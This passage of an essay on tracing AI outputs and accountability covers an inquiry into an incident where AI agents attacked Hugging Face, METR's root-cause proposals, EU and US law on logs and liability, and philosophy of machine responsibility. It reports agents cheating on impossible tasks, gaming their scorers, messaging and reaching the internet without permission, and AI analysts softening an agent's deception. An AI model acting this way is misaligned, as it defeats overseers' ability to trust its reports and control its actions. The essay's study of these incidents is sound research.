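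Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors they didn't catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about without question. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from Wijk and colleagues' footnotes. An agent had done something plainly deceptive, but the AI analyst's summary didn't make this clear. When they asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysts lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

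### How far back the investigators could go

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models and their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

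Wijk and colleagues had a good account of the test's part in the failure. They estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of agents together, some with budgets large enough to run for days. But the investigators couldn't test this account by rerunning the agents with only solvable tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so outsiders couldn't rerun it, although the weights apparently still existed.

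OpenAI's own report looked further back and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These rewards are a plausible cause. Agents could also already exchange messages on an unintended board while the main model was in training. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't tasked with checking its claims.

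The report also describes warnings that people missed. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI admits that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

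OpenAI's planned repairs address the suspected training cause. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes the company as saying that it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent that recognises a broken task and asks for clarification or stops safely. Whether this will work depends partly on the question the outside investigators couldn't examine.

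Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought the inquiry was too small and too narrow. One argued that it shouldn't count as independent because OpenAI could remove material from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. But OpenAI let the team return twice when the data proved incomplete, and Wijk and colleagues say it made no important deletions beyond those they mention. The investigators also took no payment. It would be reasonable to trust their account of what the agents did more than any conclusion about why the model was inclined to do it.

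### METR's proposal for finding root causes

On 28 July 2026, shortly before the investigators agreed their seven questions with OpenAI, METR published a plan for more thorough inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access that independent researchers would need:

- They could run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
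- They could read complete transcripts and interview staff.
- They could search the training data for similar behaviour, using a language model to label each episode.
- For the deepest inquiries, they could use ablation, which means removing part of the training data, training again and comparing the results.

Rerunning a model in varied situations can rule out a wrong explanation for its behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after researchers planted defamatory articles about Anthropic among the real ones. Closer investigation suggested that the model had taken the articles for an attempt to manipulate it, and that training against such attacks had taught it to ignore them. At first, the behavior had looked like an effort to protect Anthropic. An investigator could test which explanation is right by planting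 defamatory articles about other companies, or by presenting the same articles in a way that didn't resemble an attack.

Searching the training data shows how often a model encountered a similar situation and what reward it received. False positives can inflate the count when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10,000 of ten million training episodes contain the behaviour, and the labelling model flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9,000 real cases and 99,900 false ones, so more than nine in ten of its hits will be wrong. People would have to check a sample of the hits before anyone relied on the count.

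Even an accurate count shows only that the model could have learnt the behaviour from those episodes. Ablation tests whether it did, but overdetermination is a problem here too, because the model may learn the same habit from episodes the search missed. Reinforcement learning complicates the test further because the model produces its own training episodes as it learns, so removing early ones changes later ones.

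METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. It had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May 2026, so it wants deep investigations only for the most serious. METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's list of publications includes no root-cause investigation of an incident at Anthropic, but it also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so there may have been one that isn't listed.

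### Which kinds of cause the developers found

The developers were best at finding causes they could remove one at a time. Anthropic could reverse a change to its servers and see whether the fault disappeared. OpenAI could retire the Nerdy personality and count how often its models still mentioned goblins. It could also restore the old GPT-4o, but that reversed every change in the update at once, so it couldn't show which ones were responsible.

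Failures were also easier to trace when a program could recognise them. Searching for the word "goblin" finds nearly every case, so OpenAI could compare thousands of training outputs that way. Flattery has no such marker, so someone has to judge whether a reply is too warm. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released the update. A general willingness to cheat on impossible tasks is even harder to measure, because it can look different in every task.

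Three of the four accounts include missed warnings and bad decisions, often with exact dates. Companies can reconstruct these from alerts, test results and staff memories. The published explanations are less certain about training. OpenAI identified a reward that favoured goblins, suspected a combination of changes in GPT-4o, and found rewards that could have encouraged the agents in the Hugging Face incident. None of these findings shows how much of the behaviour each part of the training caused.

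The investigations of Claude, GPT-4o and the goblins also explained why a type of answer had become more common, which is easier than explaining a single answer, such as the pharmacist's wrong dose. Anthropic found its bugs only after complaints had been growing for weeks, and says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

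## What do laws and standards require to be traceable?

The developers in those incidents largely decided what to investigate and publish. Laws can take away some of that choice by requiring companies to keep records, explain decisions, describe their training data or pay for harm.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sets out the broadest requirement in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*. It calls on those who develop or run AI systems to ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and get answers to their questions. That would cover nearly everything the pharmacist might want to know about the 40 mg. But the principle isn't legally binding, and it applies only as far as is "consistent with the state of the art". A developer who fails to trace the dose to particular web pages therefore doesn't breach it when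 no method can do that reliably. The binding laws each cover only part of what the principle does.

### Records

The main logging rules are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation with special requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III). It can also be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one (Annex I). A general chat assistant that pharmacists ask about doses may not be high-risk on either ground. If its supplier sells it for recommending doses to individual patients, it is probably a medical device and could well fall under Annex I.

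According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise its operation. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

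Current logging software can record all of this, but for other systems the wording is vague about what must be logged. The supplier of the hospital's assistant might argue that times, token counts and error messages are enough. An investigator with only that log couldn't tell whether the old leaflet was in the context.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient when people work alongside the system, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the dispensary, the log might contain pharmacist 7's approval but not whether she knew she was meant to check the figure. The criticism of the logs is fair, but it is less clear whether Article 12 requires anything more, because its wording is so general and no court has applied it.

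Article 19 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep its logs for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, say otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. Both articles cover only logs the organisation itself controls. Six months would be long enough for the patient who falls ill in March and complains in June. But the hospital might not get the model developer's logs, because a company that only rents out the underlying model may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the assistant.

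None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The EU's reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

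A system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly. If the supplier launches its dosing assistant in July 2028, it can go on selling the same design without the required logging. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For other systems, much depends on whether switching to a new underlying model counts as a significant change. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for products such as medical devices if existing product law gives at least equivalent protection.

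Technical standards should eventually settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two of them fit together. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundations for AI logging. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects those foundations to the AI Act, and companies that follow it should benefit from a presumption that they comply with the Act. In June 2026, the international standard was a final draft and the European one was out for comment.

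The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on choosing which events to log and on storing and protecting the logs. According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, by the German engineering association VDE, companies are to identify the appropriate events through risk management. A supplier may therefore have to work out from its own risk assessment whether it must log the full text of the leaflet.

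### Explanations

A log is of little use to someone who wants to know why a computer turned her down for a contract. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice clarified what counts as meaningful.

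An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit. An expert advising a Vienna court thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check that information.

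The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company had used and to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the score it had disclosed and the one that led to the refusal.

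The suggested explanation is a version of the counterfactual test. Suppose the operator requires a score of 600 and the customer has 570 (the numbers are invented):

| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 570 | refused |
| ten years older | 590 | refused |
| an address in another district | 615 | accepted |

The company can tell her that changing her address was enough to change the result, but changing her age by ten years wasn't. She can then object that the district she lives in doesn't show whether she pays her bills.

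This kind of explanation can be useless when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. If the company had one rule that refused people from her district and another that refused people with a past debt, and she met both conditions, it could truthfully report that changing either one alone would have made no difference.

Current methods can produce similar explanations for a language model that assesses applicants. An investigator can change the address in the context and compare how often the model refuses the application over several hundred runs. The model's own account of its reasons is less suitable, because the law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. When Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, its explanation was clear and concise, but the attribution graph showed a different procedure. An attribution graph could be closer to the real procedure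 and still be as useless to the customer as a formula.

Companies often object that their methods are trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that national law can't set a general rule denying access to trade secrets. This could matter for closed models, since a supplier can't refuse outright to discuss the instructions it gives the model.

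The GDPR right might help a patient if the dosing agent entered 40 mg in the chart without anyone checking it. If a pharmacist properly reviewed the figure, the decision wasn't fully automated, so the right wouldn't apply.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. A bank could perhaps meet this requirement by telling an applicant that an employee had seen a low score and relied heavily on it, even if nobody knew why the model had produced that score. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes the more demanding view in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.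 That would be difficult without some account of the score.

The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It would cover a patient given low priority by an emergency department's triage system, but not one who got the wrong dose from an Annex I medical device. Its starting date is also open to dispute. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems without postponing Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed part of the Act includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that there are no high-risk systems for it to explain until those rules apply in December 2027.

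### Training data

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template covers the types of data and their main sources. For text collected from the web, developers list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must state the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

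Neither summary is enough to trace a single output. The developer publishes the same summary whether the assistant replies 40 mg or 20 mg, so the summary can't explain why the assistant gave one answer and not the other. The summary is also too coarse. If a developer collected text from two million domains, its EU summary would name 200,000 of them, and the three thousand old pages might all be on the other 1.8 million. Even if the summary named a large health website, that site could have published the old limit on one page and the new limit on another.

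More detail would help only up to a point. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends that companies track their training runs and give each version of their data a unique identifier, so they can later look up which datasets a model learnt from. A developer could use these records to confirm that the old pages were in the training data, but would still need retraining or an influence function to estimate what they contributed to the answer. Neither law requires the developer to publish the data or the weights that outsiders would need to make this estimate.

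The summaries are more useful for other purposes. For example, a publisher that finds its domain on the list has evidence that the developer copied its pages, whether or not those pages affected a particular answer.

### Incident reports

US state laws on developers of the most advanced models mostly require them to report serious incidents, but not to trace the causes. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report needs only a short, plain description of what happened. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

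New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Reports filed that early will often have to leave the cause open. For instance, when Hugging Face disclosed that a model had attacked it, it didn't yet know which one. Both laws deal with severe risks from advanced models, so one wrong dose is very unlikely to count as a reportable incident.

### Liability when nobody can show the technical cause

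The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person win compensation even if nobody can fully trace the output. Manufacturers have to pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they weren't negligent, and the directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that missed the deadline couldn't rely on it alone to sue the assistant's supplier.

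The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A supplier might have to hand over its logs and test results. It is less clear whether a court could order it to run new experiments, such as replaying the request without the leaflet.

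Article 10 then allows the court to presume some of what she can't prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

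The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the directive's preamble, someone who sues over an AI system doesn't have to explain how its characteristics make the case difficult to prove.

Suppose the 40 mg dose damages a patient's kidneys. She doesn't have to prove whether the figure came from the leaflet or the old web pages. She may only need to show that an assistant that states a withdrawn limit without any warning is probably less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that her injury is typical of an overdose.

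The directive also covers harm with several causes. In the earlier example, the hospital and the developer could each show that removing their own contribution would have lowered the chance of a wrong dose by only 0.05. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product can't use someone else's contribution to the damage to reduce what it owes the patient. The companies can argue about their shares afterwards, and a Shapley value might help then.

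The logging rules could make a claim easier. In an example from the preamble, a court would presume that a product is defective if it lacks the logging capability the law requires, because that breaks a safety rule. But the AI Act's logging requirement won't apply to medical devices before August 2028, so claimants can't use it this way until then.

The time limits don't match either. The patient has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. If the supplier lawfully deletes the log before she sues, it cannot disclose it, and she may have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases. The deletion may also hurt the supplier, because the log could have been its best evidence against that presumption.

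Courts will also have to decide whether a wrong dose is a product defect. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the newspaper's advice to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have been two to five minutes. The new directive treats software as a product but still excludes mere information, so the supplier could argue that "40 mg" is only information, like the horseradish advice. The patient could answer that the software is meant to give correct doses.

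## Would a system that could trace and correct its outputs be accountable?

The laws on records, explanations and compensation put their duties on suppliers, hospitals and developers. None of them makes the assistant itself answer for the wrong dose. But suppose a later version of the assistant responds to the pharmacist's complaint by showing her that the old leaflet made 40 mg more likely, and then replaces the leaflet so that her colleagues get 20 mg. It would be natural to say that the assistant has answered for its mistake. The reasoning might go like this:

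1. To be accountable for an output is to be able to show how it came about and to revise it when someone shows that it is wrong.
2. An AI system could do both.
3. Therefore, an AI system could be accountable for its outputs.

The second premise is fairly easy to accept, because it says only that a system could do these things. Claude gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, but a system's account doesn't have to come from the model alone. Software could rerun the pharmacist's request without the leaflet and give the model the results before it replied. An independent person would need to be able to repeat the experiment, since the assistant might misreport it. An account of the training data would be much harder to produce, though nobody has shown it's impossible. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first premise.

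### Accountability without a mind

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J.W. Sanders, is the best-known defence of machine accountability. They argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It must be able to change its state in response to its surroundings, change its state without being prompted, and change the rules by which its state changes.

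Whether a system has these abilities depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A pharmacist who sees the dosing agent answer differently after saving a note might say that it changes its own rules, while an engineer who sees that the weights are fixed, and that a fixed program adds the notes to the context, might disagree.

Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on something observable. For the dosing agent, we could subtract the legal limit of 20 mg from each dose and set the threshold at zero. A dose of 15 mg gives −5 and respects the threshold, while 40 mg gives +20 and violates it. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. People can respond to a bad agent by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it.

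This supports the conclusion of the argument but not its first premise. On this view, the dosing agent is accountable because it is the source of a harmful action, and an agent that could not trace or correct anything would be just as accountable. "Accountable" also means less here than usual. It identifies which system to modify or switch off, much as a mechanic's report identifies which brake to replace.

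Critics reply that accountability requires a mind. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel states such as pride and shame. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) denies that algorithms are moral agents, comparing them to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like us but experience nothing. Researchers such as Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) still study the theory of mindless morality, in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*.

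### Someone to ask, and something at stake

The first premise is only about abilities, but accountability in Bovens's sense is a relationship with a forum that can impose consequences. An assistant that wrote a perfect causal history of every answer into a file nobody read would have those abilities but would not be accountable to anyone.

Software engineers have tried to build such relationships between programs. In *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues describe accountability as a relation between an account-giver and an account-taker. The account-taker must be entitled to ask for an explanation, and the account-giver must control the process and be aware of the situation it has to explain. In their example, a cash machine has one program that interacts with the customer and another that turns the typed amount into a number. If a customer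 types "one hundred" in words, the second program fails and can report only that it found a letter where it expected a digit. That report is correct, but it becomes useful only when it reaches the first program, which has the context that the customer was typing an amount of money and can ask for digits.

The hospital could set up its software this way. The search program would report which leaflet it had returned and the leaflet's date. The dosing agent would have permission to request this information and would treat an old date as relevant to the dose. In this limited sense, machines can already be accountable to one another for the purpose of repairing the system. The hospital would still have to decide who may request what, so the programs' accountability depends on an arrangement that people made and can cancel.

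It is harder to make such a system face consequences. Reinforcement learning looks more like repair than a sanction, even though it makes low-scoring outputs less likely, because the developer can change the weights in the same way whether or not the model has anything to lose.

Companies make a better comparison. Courtenage (2023) observes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that people generally think companies are moral agents and can be responsible for what they do, so it is fair to ask whether machines could be too. A company feels no shame, but a fine still affects it because it owns money that its managers want to keep. This is a good reply to the claim that every form of accountability requires feelings. However, people control a company's conduct, and they can appear before a regulator and their careers may suffer. The dosing agent has no money, and if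 the hospital disconnects it, the loss falls on the people who relied on it.

We could try to give an agent something to lose. Suppose the hospital let a dosing agent make entries without approval while its error rate stayed low, and had trained it to try to keep that permission. Losing the permission would count as a consequence in a functional sense. But the agent would also have an incentive to hide the errors it was responsible for explaining. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. People under investigation also have an incentive to hide their errors, which is why a forum doesn't rely on their word alone.

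### Causes and reasons

Even an honest causal history may not be the kind of account a forum wants. The philosopher Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, not a demand for justification, because your height doesn't reflect your judgement about anything. She holds that people are morally responsible for whatever does reflect their judgements, including many attitudes and oversights as well as deliberate acts.

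When the patient's family asks why the assistant entered 40 mg, the leaflet's influence explains what caused the dose, as genes explain a person's height. The family also wants to know what justified entering a dose without checking the leaflet's date.

Smith was replying to David Shoemaker, whose paper has the same main title. Shoemaker (2011) argued that there are three distinct kinds of moral responsibility. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's later book of that name, sets out the developed version:

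| Kind of responsibility | What people assess | Typical responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | character | admiration, disdain | lasting cares or commitments |
| Answerability | judgement | approval, disapproval | the ability to weigh reasons for and against an act |
| Accountability | regard for others | gratitude, anger | the ability to see others' concerns as reasons, or to feel what they feel |

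Attributability in this table concerns what an act reveals about someone's character, not what caused an output. For Shoemaker, character consists of what an agent cares about and is committed to, and he excludes some actors, such as animals and very young children, who may have no character in this sense. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a stable tendency that users could reasonably dislike, but a tendency produced by training isn't yet evidence that the model cared about anything.

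Tracing can contribute most to answerability. Shoemaker's test question is why someone did one thing instead of another, which resembles the contrast between 40 mg and 20 mg. Suppose the dosing agent writes in its reasoning that the leaflet comes from the hospital's own store and that checking the national database would delay the treatment. Suppose also that removing either consideration makes the agent check the database. Tracing would then have shown that the agent's action depended on something that works like a reason, which the family could dispute. They might say that avoiding a ten-second delay doesn't justify the risk.

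I think a system's ability to trace and correct its outputs is more than a causal history of them, but it doesn't show whether the system made a judgement or only processed text about one.

For Shoemaker, accountability also involves angrily demanding that wrongdoers acknowledge what they did, which makes sense only if they can understand and meet the demand. An assistant's written apology isn't evidence that it understands what an overdose means to a patient. Talbert doubts that blame always needs a reply, since we can be angry with the dead. But his suggestion is about cruelty by another intelligent being, and an assistant that copies an old leaflet isn't being cruel.

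Smith rejects Shoemaker's threefold division. In one of Shoemaker's examples, a husband gives his wife her least favourite flowers every year, and in another, a husband has several affairs. Shoemaker says the first husband is only answerable and the second is accountable, but Smith says both are answerable and the second has done something much worse. She thinks that what Shoemaker calls accountability is answerability for breaking an obligation.

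Their dispute matters for whether machines can be accountable. If Smith is right, a system that could answer for its judgements would meet the basic condition of moral responsibility, though we would still have to ask whether it makes judgements at all. If Shoemaker is right, a system could answer for its judgements perfectly and still be unaccountable because it had no regard for anyone. On both views, a system must do more than report what caused its answer and change it.

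### Why journals refuse AI authors

Scientific journals have had to decide this question in practice. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, stated in February 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. COPE (2023) adds that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they aren't legal entities.

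The ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, similarly says that journals should not list chatbots as authors because chatbots can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically review the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for ensuring that questions about the paper's accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved. The committee expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 and kept the rule, stating in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* that humans are ultimately responsible for ensuring that AI-assisted content is accurate.

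Being able to trace its outputs wouldn't be enough for a system to meet the last condition, even if it could find the source of a wrong figure faster than most professors. Levy (2024) unintentionally suggests why in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, where he says that if the condition required only the ability to set up checks on the work, a research coordinator who had contributed nothing to the paper would satisfy it. The condition also requires an agreement, and a journal that receives a complaint in five years must be able to hold someone to it.

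Levy accepts that AI systems can't answer for a paper, but he objects that many human authors can't either. In a large medical study, one person may understand the statistics and another the trial at a single hospital, and sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole study. He sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, in which case some AI systems should already be authors. They could enforce it and remove many humans from author lists. Or they could ask each author to be accountable only for their own contribution, which he thinks would still exclude AI. His argument is a fair warning against holding AI systems to a standard that many human authors don't meet, but it doesn't show that AI systems can be accountable.

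The first premise therefore leaves out too much. A system that traced and corrected its outputs would be very useful to a forum, but the forum would still need someone to hold to account. Most people who want AI to be traceable already want to use the trace to hold people and companies responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make accountability impossible in some cases. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine learns, they may in principle be unable to predict its behaviour, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they couldn't foresee. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

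Tracing happens after the harm, so it can't give the hospital foresight it didn't have. But once an investigation has shown that withdrawn leaflets lead to wrong doses, a hospital that leaves them in its store can foresee the result, so it no longer has the excuse that it couldn't have known.

Matthias also requires more foresight than is usually needed for responsibility. Suppose tests show that 2% of the assistant's answers about doses are wrong, and pharmacists ask 1,000 such questions a week. Nobody can predict which answers will be wrong, but the hospital can expect about 20 wrong answers a week. It is responsible for deciding whether that risk is acceptable and whether to have someone check the answers. The hospital can learn the error rate from testing, without tracing any outputs.

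Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's problem into at least four gaps. One concerns who deserves blame. Two concern whether people can explain what happened, either to those affected or to the public. The last concerns whether the people who build and run a system feel obliged to prevent harm. Better tracing should help most with the two explanation gaps. It can't by itself make anyone blameworthy, and it won't make engineers more careful if they never learn what an investigation found. Some philosophers deny that there is a gap, because many people are usually responsible for a harm from AI.

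### Many hands

Having many responsible people can be just as bad for accountability. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) revisit her four barriers to accountability in the context of machine learning. One is the problem of many hands, familiar from the Ariane 5 inquiry. The others are that developers excuse errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it.

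Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Fritz Hager, a physicist at a Texas hospital, worked with the machine's operator until they could reproduce one of the faults by editing the treatment settings quickly. Their excellent tracing made it impossible to keep denying that the machine could overdose patients. But it didn't establish how much blame belonged to the programmer, to the managers who had removed the hardware safety locks of earlier models, or to those who had dismissed the first complaints.

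Tracing works well against some of the other barriers to accountability. "All software has bugs" is a weak excuse if a record shows that engineers removed a workaround without finding out what problem it was hiding. "The computer did it" is even weaker if the record identifies the person who set the search to ignore dates. Tracing doesn't address ownership without liability, which only a law or a contract can change.

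When many people are involved, a trace lists what each person did, but responsibility depends on what each was supposed to do. If the hospital has appointed one pharmacist to remove withdrawn leaflets within a week, the log shows whether she did. If nobody had that job, even a perfect trace shows only thirty people who could each have done it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes establishing afterwards who was at fault from deciding in advance what each person must do. Tracing is much better at establishing fault when those duties have already been assigned.

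### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame sometimes falls on a single human operator who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A control room indicator showed that the system had sent a relief valve the signal to close, but not whether the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing cooling water. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

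In the dispensary, the crumple zone is pharmacist 7, who approved the 40 mg two seconds after the screen opened. Better logs could make her position worse, because they record her name and the exact time of her mistake, while the decision to have her approve 300 entries an hour, or one every 12 seconds, may not be written down anywhere. *A Tech Blame Game*, published by the New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE), warns that searching for a single person to blame can hide serious problems and make a scapegoat of whoever is found.

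More tracing would help the operator only if the investigator also recorded her workload, what the screen showed, how often the assistant had been right before, and who had set the pace of her work. That would move some of the blame from her to the managers and designers, where the problem of many hands may arise again.

### Holding someone responsible without an explanation

These three problems don't prove that we have to explain an output before we can hold someone responsible for it. In many legal systems, a person who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was sound and nobody knows why the tiger attacked. This is called strict liability, and the new EU rules on defective products apply a version of it to software. The patient must still show that the 40 mg dose injured her and that it came from the assistant, since a pharmacist might have mistyped it.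 She needs a log to show this, but she doesn't need an influence function or an attribution graph.

Kroll and colleagues offered another alternative in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which sets out ways to check that an authority followed its own rules. In outline:

1. The authority fixes its rule and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope: outsiders can't read the rule, but the authority can't change it unnoticed.
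2. It applies the rule to each case.
3. It publishes a mathematical proof that each decision follows from the committed rule and the data in that case. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing either.
4. If there is a dispute, a court or other oversight body can open the envelope and judge whether the rule itself was acceptable.

One of their examples is the lottery for US visas. The draw is random, so there is no good reason why one applicant wins and another loses, and there shouldn't be. The government can still be accountable for it by proving that it didn't choose the random numbers to favour anyone.

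The hospital could similarly commit to a model version, its instructions and its search settings. Auditors could then confirm that every pharmacist got the system the hospital had approved. The check would pass even if that system gave 40 mg as its answer every time, so the hospital would still have to justify approving it. It could try to justify the approval by describing its tests and precautions, even if nobody could explain the output.

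A court can make the supplier compensate the patient for kidney damage without establishing whether the leaflet or the training data was at fault. Without that explanation, the supplier may spend money fixing the wrong one.

Tracing isn't sufficient for accountability either. The Allen Institute's OLMo models are among the easiest to trace, since anyone can obtain the weights and the training data. But the institute releases them under a licence that disclaims liability as far as the law allows. If an anonymous hobbyist built a dosing website on OLMo and published every log, an investigator could learn more about a wrong answer from the site than about almost any answer from a commercial assistant, but a patient injured by that wrong answer would have nobody to question or sue.

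### People also explain themselves badly

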